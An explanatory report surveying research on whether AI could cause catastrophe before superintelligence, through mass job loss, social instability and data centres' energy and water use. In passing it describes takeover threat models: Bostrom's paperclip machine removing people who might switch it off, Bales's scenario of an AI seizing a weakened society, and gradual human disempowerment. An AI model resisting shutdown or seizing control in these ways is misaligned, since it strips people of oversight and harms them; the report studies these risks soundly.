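# Could AI cause a catastrophe before superintelligence? Job loss, social instability and the environmental cost of data centres

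## What counts as a catastrophe, and what counts as superintelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, such as understanding language, writing computer programs or planning a project. For more than twenty years researchers have asked whether it could end civilisation. Most have worried about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person, which might escape human control. Some writers think the danger could come earlier and from more ordinary causes. In their view, AI could put so many people out of work that political order breaks down, or data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, could use so much energy and water that they worsen climate change and shortages. Others accept that these harms are real but doubt that they could bring down a civilisation.

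Part of the disagreement is about what "catastrophic" means. It can describe something very bad, something that kills hundreds of millions of people, or something from which humanity never recovers. These claims need very different evidence. A country that loses a tenth of its office jobs in a few years has a serious problem, but that alone doesn't show that the world faces a catastrophe, still less a permanent one.

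### Catastrophe, collapse and permanent loss

A global catastrophe is harm on a worldwide scale from which recovery is possible. The threshold for how much harm counts is a matter of convention. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) uses the death of a tenth of humanity, now more than 800 million people, as a rough threshold. Other researchers set it far lower. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) counts either several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), produced for the US government by the American research institute RAND, quotes a paper for the United Nations' disaster office that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage.

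Whether the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 counts as a global catastrophe depends on the threshold. RAND counts it as one under the 10-million rule. But a common estimate of its death toll is about 50 million, a little under 3% of the people then alive, which is well short of a tenth. A nuclear war followed by global cooling and mass starvation, a sequence that Arnscheidt and colleagues mention, might reach a tenth.

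A definition based only on the number of deaths would also include cancer, which kills about 10 million people a year, and cardiovascular disease, which kills more than 20 million, as RAND points out. These are not usually considered global catastrophes, so RAND infers that the UN paper's definition was meant to cover new and sudden events. RAND's own category also includes harms that build up slowly, and its example is the spread of AI through critical infrastructure. Including slow harms matters for job loss and warming, because both would take years to reach their worst effects.

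Civilisational collapse is the loss of the states, trade and infrastructure on which large populations depend, whether or not anyone later rebuilds them. In the Late Bronze Age collapse, a standard historical case, several states of the eastern Mediterranean fell within a few generations around 1200 BC. People went on living there, and new states eventually formed. But that collapse was regional, and Bronze Age farmers could get by without distant suppliers, which most people now can't. Arnscheidt and colleagues stress that most people depend for food on industrial farming, with its machinery, fertiliser and high-yield crops. They therefore define a global collapse as a rapid slide into a condition where the world economy no longer keeps most people alive.

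An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The idea goes back to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a similar definition in *The Precipice* (2020) and gives two hypothetical cases in which people survive. In one, they have damaged the environment so badly that they can never re-establish civilisation. In the other, a totalitarian regime takes over the whole world and never loses power. No existential catastrophe has ever happened. A 2022 US law on global catastrophic risk uses "existential" only for extinction. The broader definition suits the present question better, because it is not obvious how unemployment could kill everyone.

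A definition based on permanent loss is also harder to apply than one based on a death toll, because nobody can observe that a loss is permanent. A society that hasn't recovered after a century may recover in the next one.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) reports that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the name in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it. Researchers still have no agreed test for AGI. According to the survey *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), some define it by the tasks a system can do, some by how well it acts on its own in new situations, and some would rather measure how much AI changes the economy.

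*A Definition of AGI* (2025) offers one of the more exact definitions. Its standard is the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It splits intelligence into ten broad abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory especially weak. Newer models have made those totals out of date. The unevenness across abilities is a more useful finding than the totals, because it shows that a system can be far ahead of people at one thing and behind them at another.

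Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Some writers use the word more loosely, for any AI that surpasses human intelligence, but the range of tasks and the size of the lead both matter. Chess programs, which have beaten the best players for about twenty years, are not considered superintelligent because they excel at only one task.

No AI known to the public in December 2026 meets that standard. The best models work as agents, carrying out long tasks step by step with little supervision. They write software, work through advanced mathematics and help with scientific research, often as well as a skilled professional. Their abilities are still uneven, and they can fail at things most people find easy.

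Whether this already counts as AGI depends on the definition, but it isn't superintelligence. "Before superintelligence" therefore covers today's models and their successors, up to and including AGI. Forecasters disagree about how long that period will last.

An AI system doesn't need to be highly intelligent to do damage in that period. Arnscheidt and colleagues think that advances in AI could lead to catastrophe well before AGI, for example by destabilising economies and societies, although they assert this in one sentence and cite others for the argument. The link to intelligence is weaker still for data centres, because a mediocre model with a billion users could use more power than a highly capable one with a thousand. As Chin notes, the hazard is the energy data centres use, whatever their models can do.

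### From a first harm to a permanent loss

What would someone have to show, then, to establish that one of these harms could end in an existential catastrophe? Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a useful way to lay the argument out, which they call a pathway-and-barrier approach. They break the route to disaster into steps, and at each step they ask what would normally stop things from going further. Slightly simplified, and with job loss as the example, the chain runs like this:

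1. There is an initial harm. Firms replace a large share of their staff with AI.
2. The harm spreads. People without wages stop spending, and businesses that never touched AI start to fail.
3. Attempts to stop it fail. Benefits, new taxes, public works and restrictions on AI all come too late or do too little.
4. A civilisation-scale disaster follows. States lose the ability to keep order and supply food over much of the world.
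5. Recovery fails for good. The survivors never regain the capacity to rebuild.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the sequence as an illustration and allow that steps can merge or happen out of order. Their main point is that every arrow needs its own argument. Evidence that AI destroys jobs is relevant to step 1 but tells us very little about step 4, which depends on how governments, armies and food systems hold up under strain. Studies of hiring don't measure that.

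Real events show how a chain can run some way and then stop. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* got stuck in the Suez Canal, and trade losses ran to billions of dollars. The blockage shows how the global economy can amplify a small accident, as Arnscheidt and colleagues argue, but salvage crews freed the ship within a week. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, one very large sell order and the trading algorithms that reacted to it wiped almost $1 trillion off American shares, but prices rebounded in less than half an hour. Chin presents the crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of control to AI, since traders had spent years handing their work to machines before anything went wrong. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can spread a shock faster than people can follow, but it is weak evidence about collapse and no evidence about permanent collapse.

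The same point has a simple mathematical form. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, and let *Q* be the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome once *C* has happened. Sienicki and Sienicki write the total risk as

P(existential catastrophe) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential catastrophe without *C*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *C* has a 5% chance of happening and that humanity would come through it nine times out of ten. The first term is then 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. If new research shows that *C* is twice as likely as previously thought, the first term doubles to 1%. But that research is not evidence about *Q*, and if *Q* is really 99.9%, the term is only 0.01%, even with the higher chance of disaster. A writer who proves that a catastrophe is likely still has to show how likely it is to be permanent.

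The last term, gradual disempowerment, describes how people might hand over so many decisions to AI that they permanently lose their influence over the economy and the state, without any disaster along the way. A count of deaths or ruined cities would miss it. Anyone who predicts it still has to argue that the loss would be permanent, because delegation that people can take back doesn't qualify.

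There are two reasons not to use the chain to dismiss worries. First, the links aren't independent. A depression that spreads the harm at step 2 also reduces the tax revenue that governments need at step 3, so estimating each link separately and multiplying the results may give a probability that is far too low. Second, nobody has ever watched a global civilisation collapse, so direct evidence for the last two steps is bound to be thin. That leaves those steps unproven but doesn't rule them out. Sienicki and Sienicki estimate no probabilities. They think systems short of superintelligence can become dangerous through wide deployment and heavy dependence, but they add that this doesn't show such systems could produce an existential outcome.

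### Causes and risk factors

A harm can matter a great deal even if it wouldn't cause a catastrophe by itself. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely, and the term is most useful for things that couldn't cause one on their own. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *existential risk factor* also describes the opposite, a security factor, which makes such a catastrophe less likely. Similarly, in public health, doctors count deaths by disease but also ask how many of those deaths would be avoided if nobody smoked, though smoking is not itself a disease.

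Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic is 2%, and mass unemployment raises it to 3% by leaving governments weak and distracted. Unemployment has then added one percentage point of risk, even though the pathogen would be the direct cause of the catastrophe. The 3% already includes that point, so listing unemployment as a separate 1% risk, for a total of 4%, would count the same risk twice.

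Ord's example of a large risk factor is war between great powers. He puts the total chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and thinks that removing the prospect of such a war might remove as much as a tenth of that risk. That would be more than one and a half percentage points, which exceeds the risk he assigns to all natural causes combined, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

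The burden of proof changes as well. Showing that job loss could directly cause an existential catastrophe requires defending all five steps, while showing that it is a risk factor only requires evidence that it weakens a barrier in some other chain. The second claim is much easier to believe, but the effect is much harder to measure, since no one can observe a probability move from 2% to 3%. A bad recession or a run of incompetent governments might also qualify as a risk factor, so the interesting question about any risk factor is how much it raises the probability of catastrophe.

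### Two pathways

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists energy use and the displacement of workers among AI's social risks, which researchers usually separate from existential ones. She doubts that the separation holds, and her accumulative hypothesis is that many such harms could add up to an unrecoverable collapse. Chin labels both energy use and the displacement of workers as catastrophic risks, two of the six he lists for AI. In his pathway for jobs, AI with general abilities displaces human labour, and people then lose autonomy. He gives political instability after mass unemployment as an example of a second-order effect. In his pathway for data centres, energy-hungry buildings increase the use of carbon-heavy power, which leads to "environmental harm". Both pathways end before they reach a catastrophe. Environmental harm, for example, is far short of the several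 million deaths in Chin's own definition, and he attaches no probability or severity to either pathway.

This report therefore tests two chains of events. In one, people lose their jobs to AI and the loss of income leads to political instability. In the other, data centres damage the climate, water supplies, power grids and air. Engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and wars could each cause a catastrophe without unemployment or data centres, so they are relevant here only when they are part of one of these chains. For example, job losses could bring down a government, leaving it unable to contain an outbreak.

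## The view that smaller harms can add up to collapse

Neither job loss nor the environmental damage from data centres seems severe enough to end a civilisation on its own. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts that no single use of AI is an immediate existential threat. She worries about many harms happening at once in a world where markets, governments, power grids and armies depend on one another. A society that could survive any one of these harms might not survive all of them together.

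### Two routes to the same end

Most arguments about existential risk from AI describe a single abrupt event, usually the act of a superintelligence, that kills everyone or leaves humanity unable to recover. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis. The best-known illustration is Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an engineer tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as it can. The machine has no ill will, but it gets rid of people because they might switch it off and because it could turn their bodies into paperclips. The story assumes that a machine can be extremely intelligent and still have a trivial goal, and that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off.

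Under her accumulative hypothesis, society could collapse without such a machine. Many smaller disruptions would build up over the years and weaken its ability to absorb shocks, until some trigger caused a collapse from which it couldn't recover. The accumulated damage, more than the trigger, would be to blame. She compares the build-up to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate.

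Kasirzadeh says there is no inherent reason to think her route less plausible than the decisive one, but she doesn't claim it is more likely. Her claim is modest, since two routes can be equally plausible and both very improbable.

### How a small failure becomes a large one

She draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to explain how minor harms could bring down a civilisation. This approach divides the process into four stages: an initial disturbance, its spread through a network, its amplification, and a tipping point after which the whole system changes state.

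Electricity grids, one of her examples, show all four. In August 2003 a few power lines in Ohio failed. The current they had carried moved to neighbouring lines, which overloaded and shut down, pushing more current onto the rest. Within hours the grid passed the point where operators could stop the failures from spreading, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

AI systems could fail in a similar way. If one model's mistake becomes another model's input, the error can grow. A disturbance can also feed back on itself and get larger each time, as the price falls did in the 2010 flash crash.

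Kasirzadeh then applies the four stages to three parts of society. In the economy, AI takes over routine office work, and the gains go mainly to people who already have the resources to use it. In politics, a government uses AI to watch its citizens, they resist, and it responds by watching them more closely, which weakens democratic institutions over time. In the military, AI changes the balance of power between states, and that affects which technologies they fund. Each part also disturbs the others. Mass unemployment, for example, changes how people vote and how much a government can afford to spend on defence.

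The comparison with a power grid has limits. Engineers know how much current each line can carry, so they can simulate a failure before it happens. Nobody can similarly calculate how unemployment affects trust in the courts, or how much distrust a state can bear. Kasirzadeh gives no equations or estimates for these links and leaves them to future simulations. Her analysis therefore describes what an accumulative collapse would look like, but doesn't show that the world is close to one. Even after the 2003 blackout passed a tipping point, engineers restored most of the supply within about two days.

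### The "perfect storm" of 2040

She illustrates the idea with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for the harms that have built up by then: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI assistants run much of daily life, and even fridges and mirrors exchange data. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks, and small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

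In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Few of the hoped-for new jobs appeared, because AI systems took over their own maintenance and even creative development. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs, each with its own technology and financial system.

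In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. Protests and riots follow, and years of propaganda have left people too suspicious of one another to cooperate in restoring order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail as conditions change around them. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. By this point, recovery is extremely hard and irreversible collapse is a real possibility.

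The attack, not unemployment, sets off the collapse in this scenario. If everyone in 2040 still had a job, the same attack would still black out three continents, and hospitals would still lose power. Unemployment does make the aftermath worse, because people with no income and little faith in their government are more likely to riot, and a government with a smaller tax base has less to spend on repairs. The scenario therefore supports calling job loss a risk factor, but not the stronger claim that job loss could cause a collapse by itself.

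The choice of trigger is also odd. According to the hypothesis, a society that has become fragile enough could collapse after a modest shock. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents is an enormous shock, and it would be a disaster even for a healthy society with full employment. A better illustration would have used a shock that the world could withstand in 2025, such as a regional bank failure or a bad harvest, and shown why it could not do so in 2040.

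AI's energy use is on Kasirzadeh's list of social risks, but it plays no part in her scenario. The scenario contains no overheated climate and no shortage of water or electricity before the attack. AI "sustainability assistants" even help its cities use resources more efficiently. The claim that data centres could contribute to an accumulative collapse therefore needs a separate argument.

### Two objections and her replies

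Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without killing off humanity or making recovery impossible. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, so a failure in one place can quickly become global. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

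This reply answers part of the objection. When an ancient state fell, there were usually other societies that could trade with the survivors, take in refugees and keep skills alive. A global collapse might leave nobody to do this, so the historical record is less reassuring than it seems. But the objection was also about recovery, and tight connections explain how far a disaster spreads, not how long it lasts. COVID-19 is an awkward example for her. It killed millions of people, yet most economies were growing again within two years, and the connections that spread the virus also helped spread the research and vaccines. Whether people could rebuild after something much worse depends on what survives, such as skills, tools and farmland, which she doesn't discuss.

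The second objection is that the model is too complex to be useful, because nobody could track how thousands of small disruptions add up. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage. She argues that the paperclip story is elegant but ignores how AI interacts with society, and that governments could use a more realistic model to decide what to monitor. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

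A danger can be real even if it is hard to model, but calling for more tracking doesn't do much to answer critics who say that nobody can do the tracking. She leaves the choice of a critical threshold to other work and lists the early warning signs of collapse among the open questions. Until someone fills those gaps, almost any course of events would fit the hypothesis, because a decade of worsening crises would look like accumulation and a decade of improvement could be one of the temporary recoveries she allows for on the way down. To be testable, the hypothesis needs a prediction that could turn out false, for example that countries hit by several shocks in a row should recover more slowly from each new one. Researchers could check that against past wars, recessions and epidemics.

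### Making known dangers more likely

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make the weaker claim that AI could be a risk factor. They consider only AI that already exists or that developers have a clear path to building, and ask how it could worsen recognised dangers such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change.

They look at how AI changes the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and how it changes what people know and believe. They then trace how each effect could feed into a particular danger. In a pandemic, for example, governments need people to accept quarantines and vaccines. Social media companies use AI to choose which posts people see, and because these programs are designed to hold attention, they often favour alarming or false claims. If fewer people trust public health advice as a result,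 the same virus kills more people. With nuclear weapons, they worry that a race to build better AI could raise tension between rival states and make a first strike more likely.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw these connections as a diagram with seven kinds of causal link, which include carbon emissions but not job loss. They cite an estimate that training a single language model released 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, equivalent to 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. A thousand such models would account for less than a hundred-thousandth of the world's annual emissions. Training runs have since grown enormously, so the estimate is a poor guide to emissions from today's data centres. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also describe an indirect link to climate change, in which AI spreads misinformation and makes it harder for the public to agree on what to do. That link would hold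 even if every data centre ran on clean power.

Each of these connections is believable, but the paper doesn't show how strong any of them is. It also explicitly sets aside the question of AI's net effect. For instance, AI might help scientists design vaccines faster, which would reduce the risk from pandemics. The paper therefore shows that current AI could be an existential risk factor, but leaves open whether it is one on balance.

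Neither paper explains exactly why several harms together should be worse than the same harms apart. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, deals with that question directly. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. In symbols, if *H* is the harm done, the claim is that

*H*(A and B together) > *H*(A alone) + *H*(B alone)

Suppose a wave of cyberattacks alone would cost a country $10 billion and a rise in unemployment alone would cost it $20 billion. If the two together would cost $50 billion, the extra $20 billion comes from their interaction.

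Bales argues that collapse depends mainly on society's capacity to respond. Some harms damage the institutions needed to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality can do this by breaking the social contract. Ambitious people who find no place in the elite may try to overthrow it, with support from others who feel left out. A long run of emergencies can also exhaust a government, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. The rich may be slow to act because private hospitals and gated communities protect them from the worst effects. People who disagree about what is happening will also struggle to settle on a remedy.

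This account of how harms interact is more convincing than the perfect storm, because it identifies a mechanism that historians and economists can study. Bales acknowledges that it is one-sided. He notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that reduces other harms, but he omits such cases because he wants to explore how things could go badly wrong. He also omits AI's effects on the climate.

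He also assumes that no AI is all-powerful, that many people and institutions share power, that change is slow enough for humans to follow, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit as the paperclip machine does. He drops these assumptions when he reaches his three possible endings: a few people or states gain extreme power, humans hand most decisions to AI systems that serve them badly, or an AI takes over a society too damaged to resist. None is a collapse in which states and trade disappear, although he mentions separately that a weakened society would be more exposed to pandemics and nuclear war.

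### Losing control without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how humans could hand over control for good without any AI plotting against them.

Their argument starts from why the economy, culture and the state serve people today. Some reasons are deliberate, such as voting, boycotts and strikes. The authors think institutions' inability to function without people matters more, though it is less visible. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Firms therefore need workers to make things and customers with wages to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep the population healthy and educated.

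If machines could do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply, a company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that didn't. Most people would lose their wages, and with them their power as consumers. The state would raise its money from AI companies and have less reason to care what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, where rulers who don't depend on taxing their citizens can more easily ignore them. Culture could follow a similar course once machines produce most of what people read and watch.

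The paper argues that the obvious remedy, for the state to tax the AI companies and share out the money, would only move the problem. People who once had some power over the government, because it needed their taxes, would now depend on it for their income. If it later stopped acting in their interest, they would have little to bargain with.

They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people live comfortably but no longer decide anything important. In the more severe one, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich on paper, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Data centres would then harm people by competing for scarce resources, even if they didn't pollute. Chin bases his pathway for gradual loss of control on this account, and his flowchart reaches the point where people can't afford to survive.

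Job loss has almost opposite political effects in the two accounts. In the perfect storm, Kasirzadeh imagines jobless crowds and governments that can't keep order. Kulveit and colleagues imagine governments that can use AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to stop a protest before it starts. The two can't both be true of the same country at the same time, but one could lead to the other. Bales suggests a sequence in which AI first weakens a state and an authoritarian coup then creates a much stronger one. Evidence that unemployment causes unrest would support Kasirzadeh's account and, if anything, count against the other.

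Kulveit and colleagues assume "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions", from office work and government to art and companionship. Their simplified model of the economy goes further, with the share of tasks that only humans can do falling to zero. That level of ability is at least AGI, and considerably beyond the systems of December 2026. Their argument does not depend on a sudden leap in ability or a single dominant machine.

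The AI still doesn't have to be superintelligent, because it can compete on price as well as ability. A machine that is only as good as an average accountant but costs a hundredth as much will replace most accountants. The later stages of gradual disempowerment are harder to separate from superintelligence. They include laws and financial markets too complex for any human to understand, and a state that can predict and prevent every revolt. Gradual disempowerment could therefore begin without superintelligence, but the claim that it would be permanent relies on much more powerful AI.

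That claim at least comes with reasons, unlike the perfect storm scenario. Past tyrannies depended on soldiers who could refuse to shoot and workers who could stop working, but a fully automated state would need neither. Any country that tried to reverse course would also be at a disadvantage against its competitors. These reasons suggest that recovery would be difficult, which could mean anything from taking a few decades to never happening.

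### What if people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe only feedback that makes things worse. In both accounts, people lose their jobs, wealth or privacy, the damage leads to more damage, and almost nothing counteracts it. He considers this a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt.

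Jedlička finds reasons for doubt in history. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The upheavals of industrialisation later produced socialist movements and their opponents, and both changed their societies. Jedlička sees early signs of something similar with AI, such as hunger strikes against its development, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 American screenwriters' strike, whose demands included limits on AI. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. He imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology, and radicals who have lost their livelihoods to it.

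Countries would also respond differently. The European Union has strong traditions of worker protection and social security, which might soften the shock of job loss, while the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore thinks a mixture of outcomes is more likely than a single global slide into disempowerment.

Defenders of the two papers can rightly point out that Kasirzadeh does include conflict. Her scenario contains riots and wars, and in a footnote she asks when stabilising feedback stops being strong enough to contain a crisis. But the criticism is fair that resistance in her scenario only ever adds to the damage. Before 2040, voters never elect a government that successfully taxes the AI companies, and no strike wins workers a share of the gains.

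Kulveit and colleagues have a stronger reply because they address why people wouldn't notice the danger and stop it. Companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and a country that restricted AI could fall behind one that didn't. Workers would also lose their main source of leverage, since a strike puts little pressure on an employer who no longer needs the strikers. The Luddites could even be evidence for this view, since they resisted fiercely and the machines spread anyway. Jedlička himself concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

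A very simple model shows what is at stake. Let *D* be the damage that society has suffered so far. Each year that damage causes new damage equal to a fraction *a* of itself, while governments, courts, engineers and protesters repair a fraction *r*. Then

*D*(next year) = *D*(this year) × (1 + *a* − *r*)

If *a* is 10% and *r* is 5%, the damage grows by 5% a year and doubles in about 14 years. If *r* is 15% instead, the damage halves in about the same time. A writer who argues that *a* is large has therefore shown very little until they also discuss *r*.

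The harder problem is that *r* won't stay constant. Bales gives reasons to expect it to fall as harm builds up, because exhausted governments and divided publics are worse at repairing things. Jedlička gives reasons to expect it to rise, because people losing their livelihoods have more cause to organise and politicians have more cause to listen. Both have happened before. The accumulative hypothesis depends mainly on which effect would be stronger under mass unemployment, and neither side has measured that.

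Jedlička also objects that gradual scenarios overlook the effects of expectation. People act on what they believe is coming, and their actions can change what comes. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. He applies this to the "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes so rapid that it transforms the world. He argues that the belief that it is near could cause a sharp break in society long before any such point. He calls this a "social singularity", but only if the reaction is strong enough to redirect the development or use of AI.

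The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who describe one such effect. If people expect machines to take over an occupation, they stop training for it and firms stop investing in staff, so the change arrives sooner. But Kulveit and colleagues only consider how expectations speed up the change. Jedlička points out that expectations could also stop it, because a widely believed prediction of mass unemployment might lead to the protests and laws that prevent it.

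If expectation alone can cause upheaval, political trouble could start before AI has replaced even 4% of jobs, let alone 40%. Jedlička notes that whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused them. A backlash could slow AI down and make everyone safer, but it could also turn violent, or fail and leave the existing powers stronger. He doesn't claim to know which would happen, and he allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out.

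## The view that these harms are serious but survivable

Plenty of people who worry about AI don't think that unemployment or data centres could end civilisation, though for different reasons. Many researchers on existential risk think that only an agent able to overpower humanity, or a weapon of similar reach, could do that. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for laws, firms and workers to adjust. Some critics consider job loss and the concentration of power the real dangers of AI, and dismiss extinction as speculation.

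### What it would take to end humanity

In a passage of *The Precipice* that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord says that by catastrophe he means "a single decisive event", not a combination of events that are bad in total. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, made a similar distinction in 2023, after leaving Google to speak openly about the technology. He told CNN that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI systems, and that he didn't consider hers "existentially serious".

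People who hold this view start from how hard it would be to kill everyone. People live all over the world in very different conditions, and Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail. A hostile superintelligence could be the reason, because it could anticipate people's defences and look for survivors. An engineered virus might also reach almost everyone. Unemployment involves no deliberate effort to find survivors, and a depression that ruins one country may leave farmers in another still growing food.

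Job loss and pollution from data centres also depend on a working civilisation to continue. If power grids failed for good, the data centres would stop emitting, and the AI that had taken people's jobs would stop working. The carbon dioxide already in the air would stay there, and a war that began in the chaos wouldn't end with the blackout. But the original causes would stop getting worse, whereas a superintelligence might keep its own power supply running.

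*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, including one with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence. He says that people can recover from a cybersecurity mistake, but that an existential risk offers no second chance. Most economic and environmental harms seem closer to the cybersecurity mistake, since a government that handles one wave of layoffs badly can try something else in the next.

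This is a good argument against extinction by unemployment, but it is weaker against other kinds of existential catastrophe. A civilisation could stay in ruins, or a regime could hold power permanently, without anyone hunting down survivors. Ord's wording doesn't settle the matter, because the environmental ruin in one of his examples could build up over decades. If the "decisive event" is the point at which recovery becomes impossible, a slow process could lead to it.

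### A technology that spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades. They base this on how societies take up new technology. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, with effects that depend on what people and institutions do with it. The word doesn't mean trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

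They separate several steps that public debate often treats as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations then rearrange their work and rules around them. Different things limit the speed of each step. A laboratory might take only a few months to train a model that reads X-rays, for example, but however good the model was, a hospital would still have to fit it into its routines, retrain staff and find out who is liable for mistakes.

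The 2025 newsletter post *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives evidence that access to a technology does not guarantee its use. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known. The AI figures are old by the field's standards, but the air traffic example shows that some delays have little to do with how good the technology is.

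If that is right, the first harm in the job-loss chain arrives slowly enough for people to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, and they describe their labour forecasts as more aggressive than those of most economists who study the subject. They don't oppose regulation of present harms. A review in the law journal Jotwell points out that their case against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on worker displacement or environmental damage.

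Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to catastrophic risks is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks it can't predict. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight Institute, they argue that trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads the defences across society. But governments have to pay for resilience, and they warn that those that don't may later have to take harsher and less effective measures. Their optimism therefore depends partly on governments doing what they recommend.

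The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes the claim that advanced AI would be slow to spread. A separate critique, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that even if the effects arrive gradually at first, that doesn't mean AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. Unlike electricity, AI might help to invent better versions of itself.

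Recent evidence also casts doubt on one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own predictions, that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than the most expert and best-prepared people they could recruit, and that training the humans didn't appear to close the gap. The prediction hasn't clearly failed, because persuading people in general isn't quite the same as persuading them to act against their own interests, but it looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2025.

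The hardest case for their view is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. They think it wouldn't produce superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the software. But they concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026) makes a similar concession in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, where he says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break of that kind. He adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He made the general case again in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

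### Present harms as the real danger

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, sorts AI's risks by the evidence for them. He calls labour displacement, bias and the concentration of power "observable", and a superintelligence with the wrong goals "speculative". He cites figures that more than 300 million jobs are at risk and that four companies control 90% of AI computing power. He doesn't claim these harms will end civilisation. His table rates labour displacement as highly tractable, meaning governments could do a lot about it.

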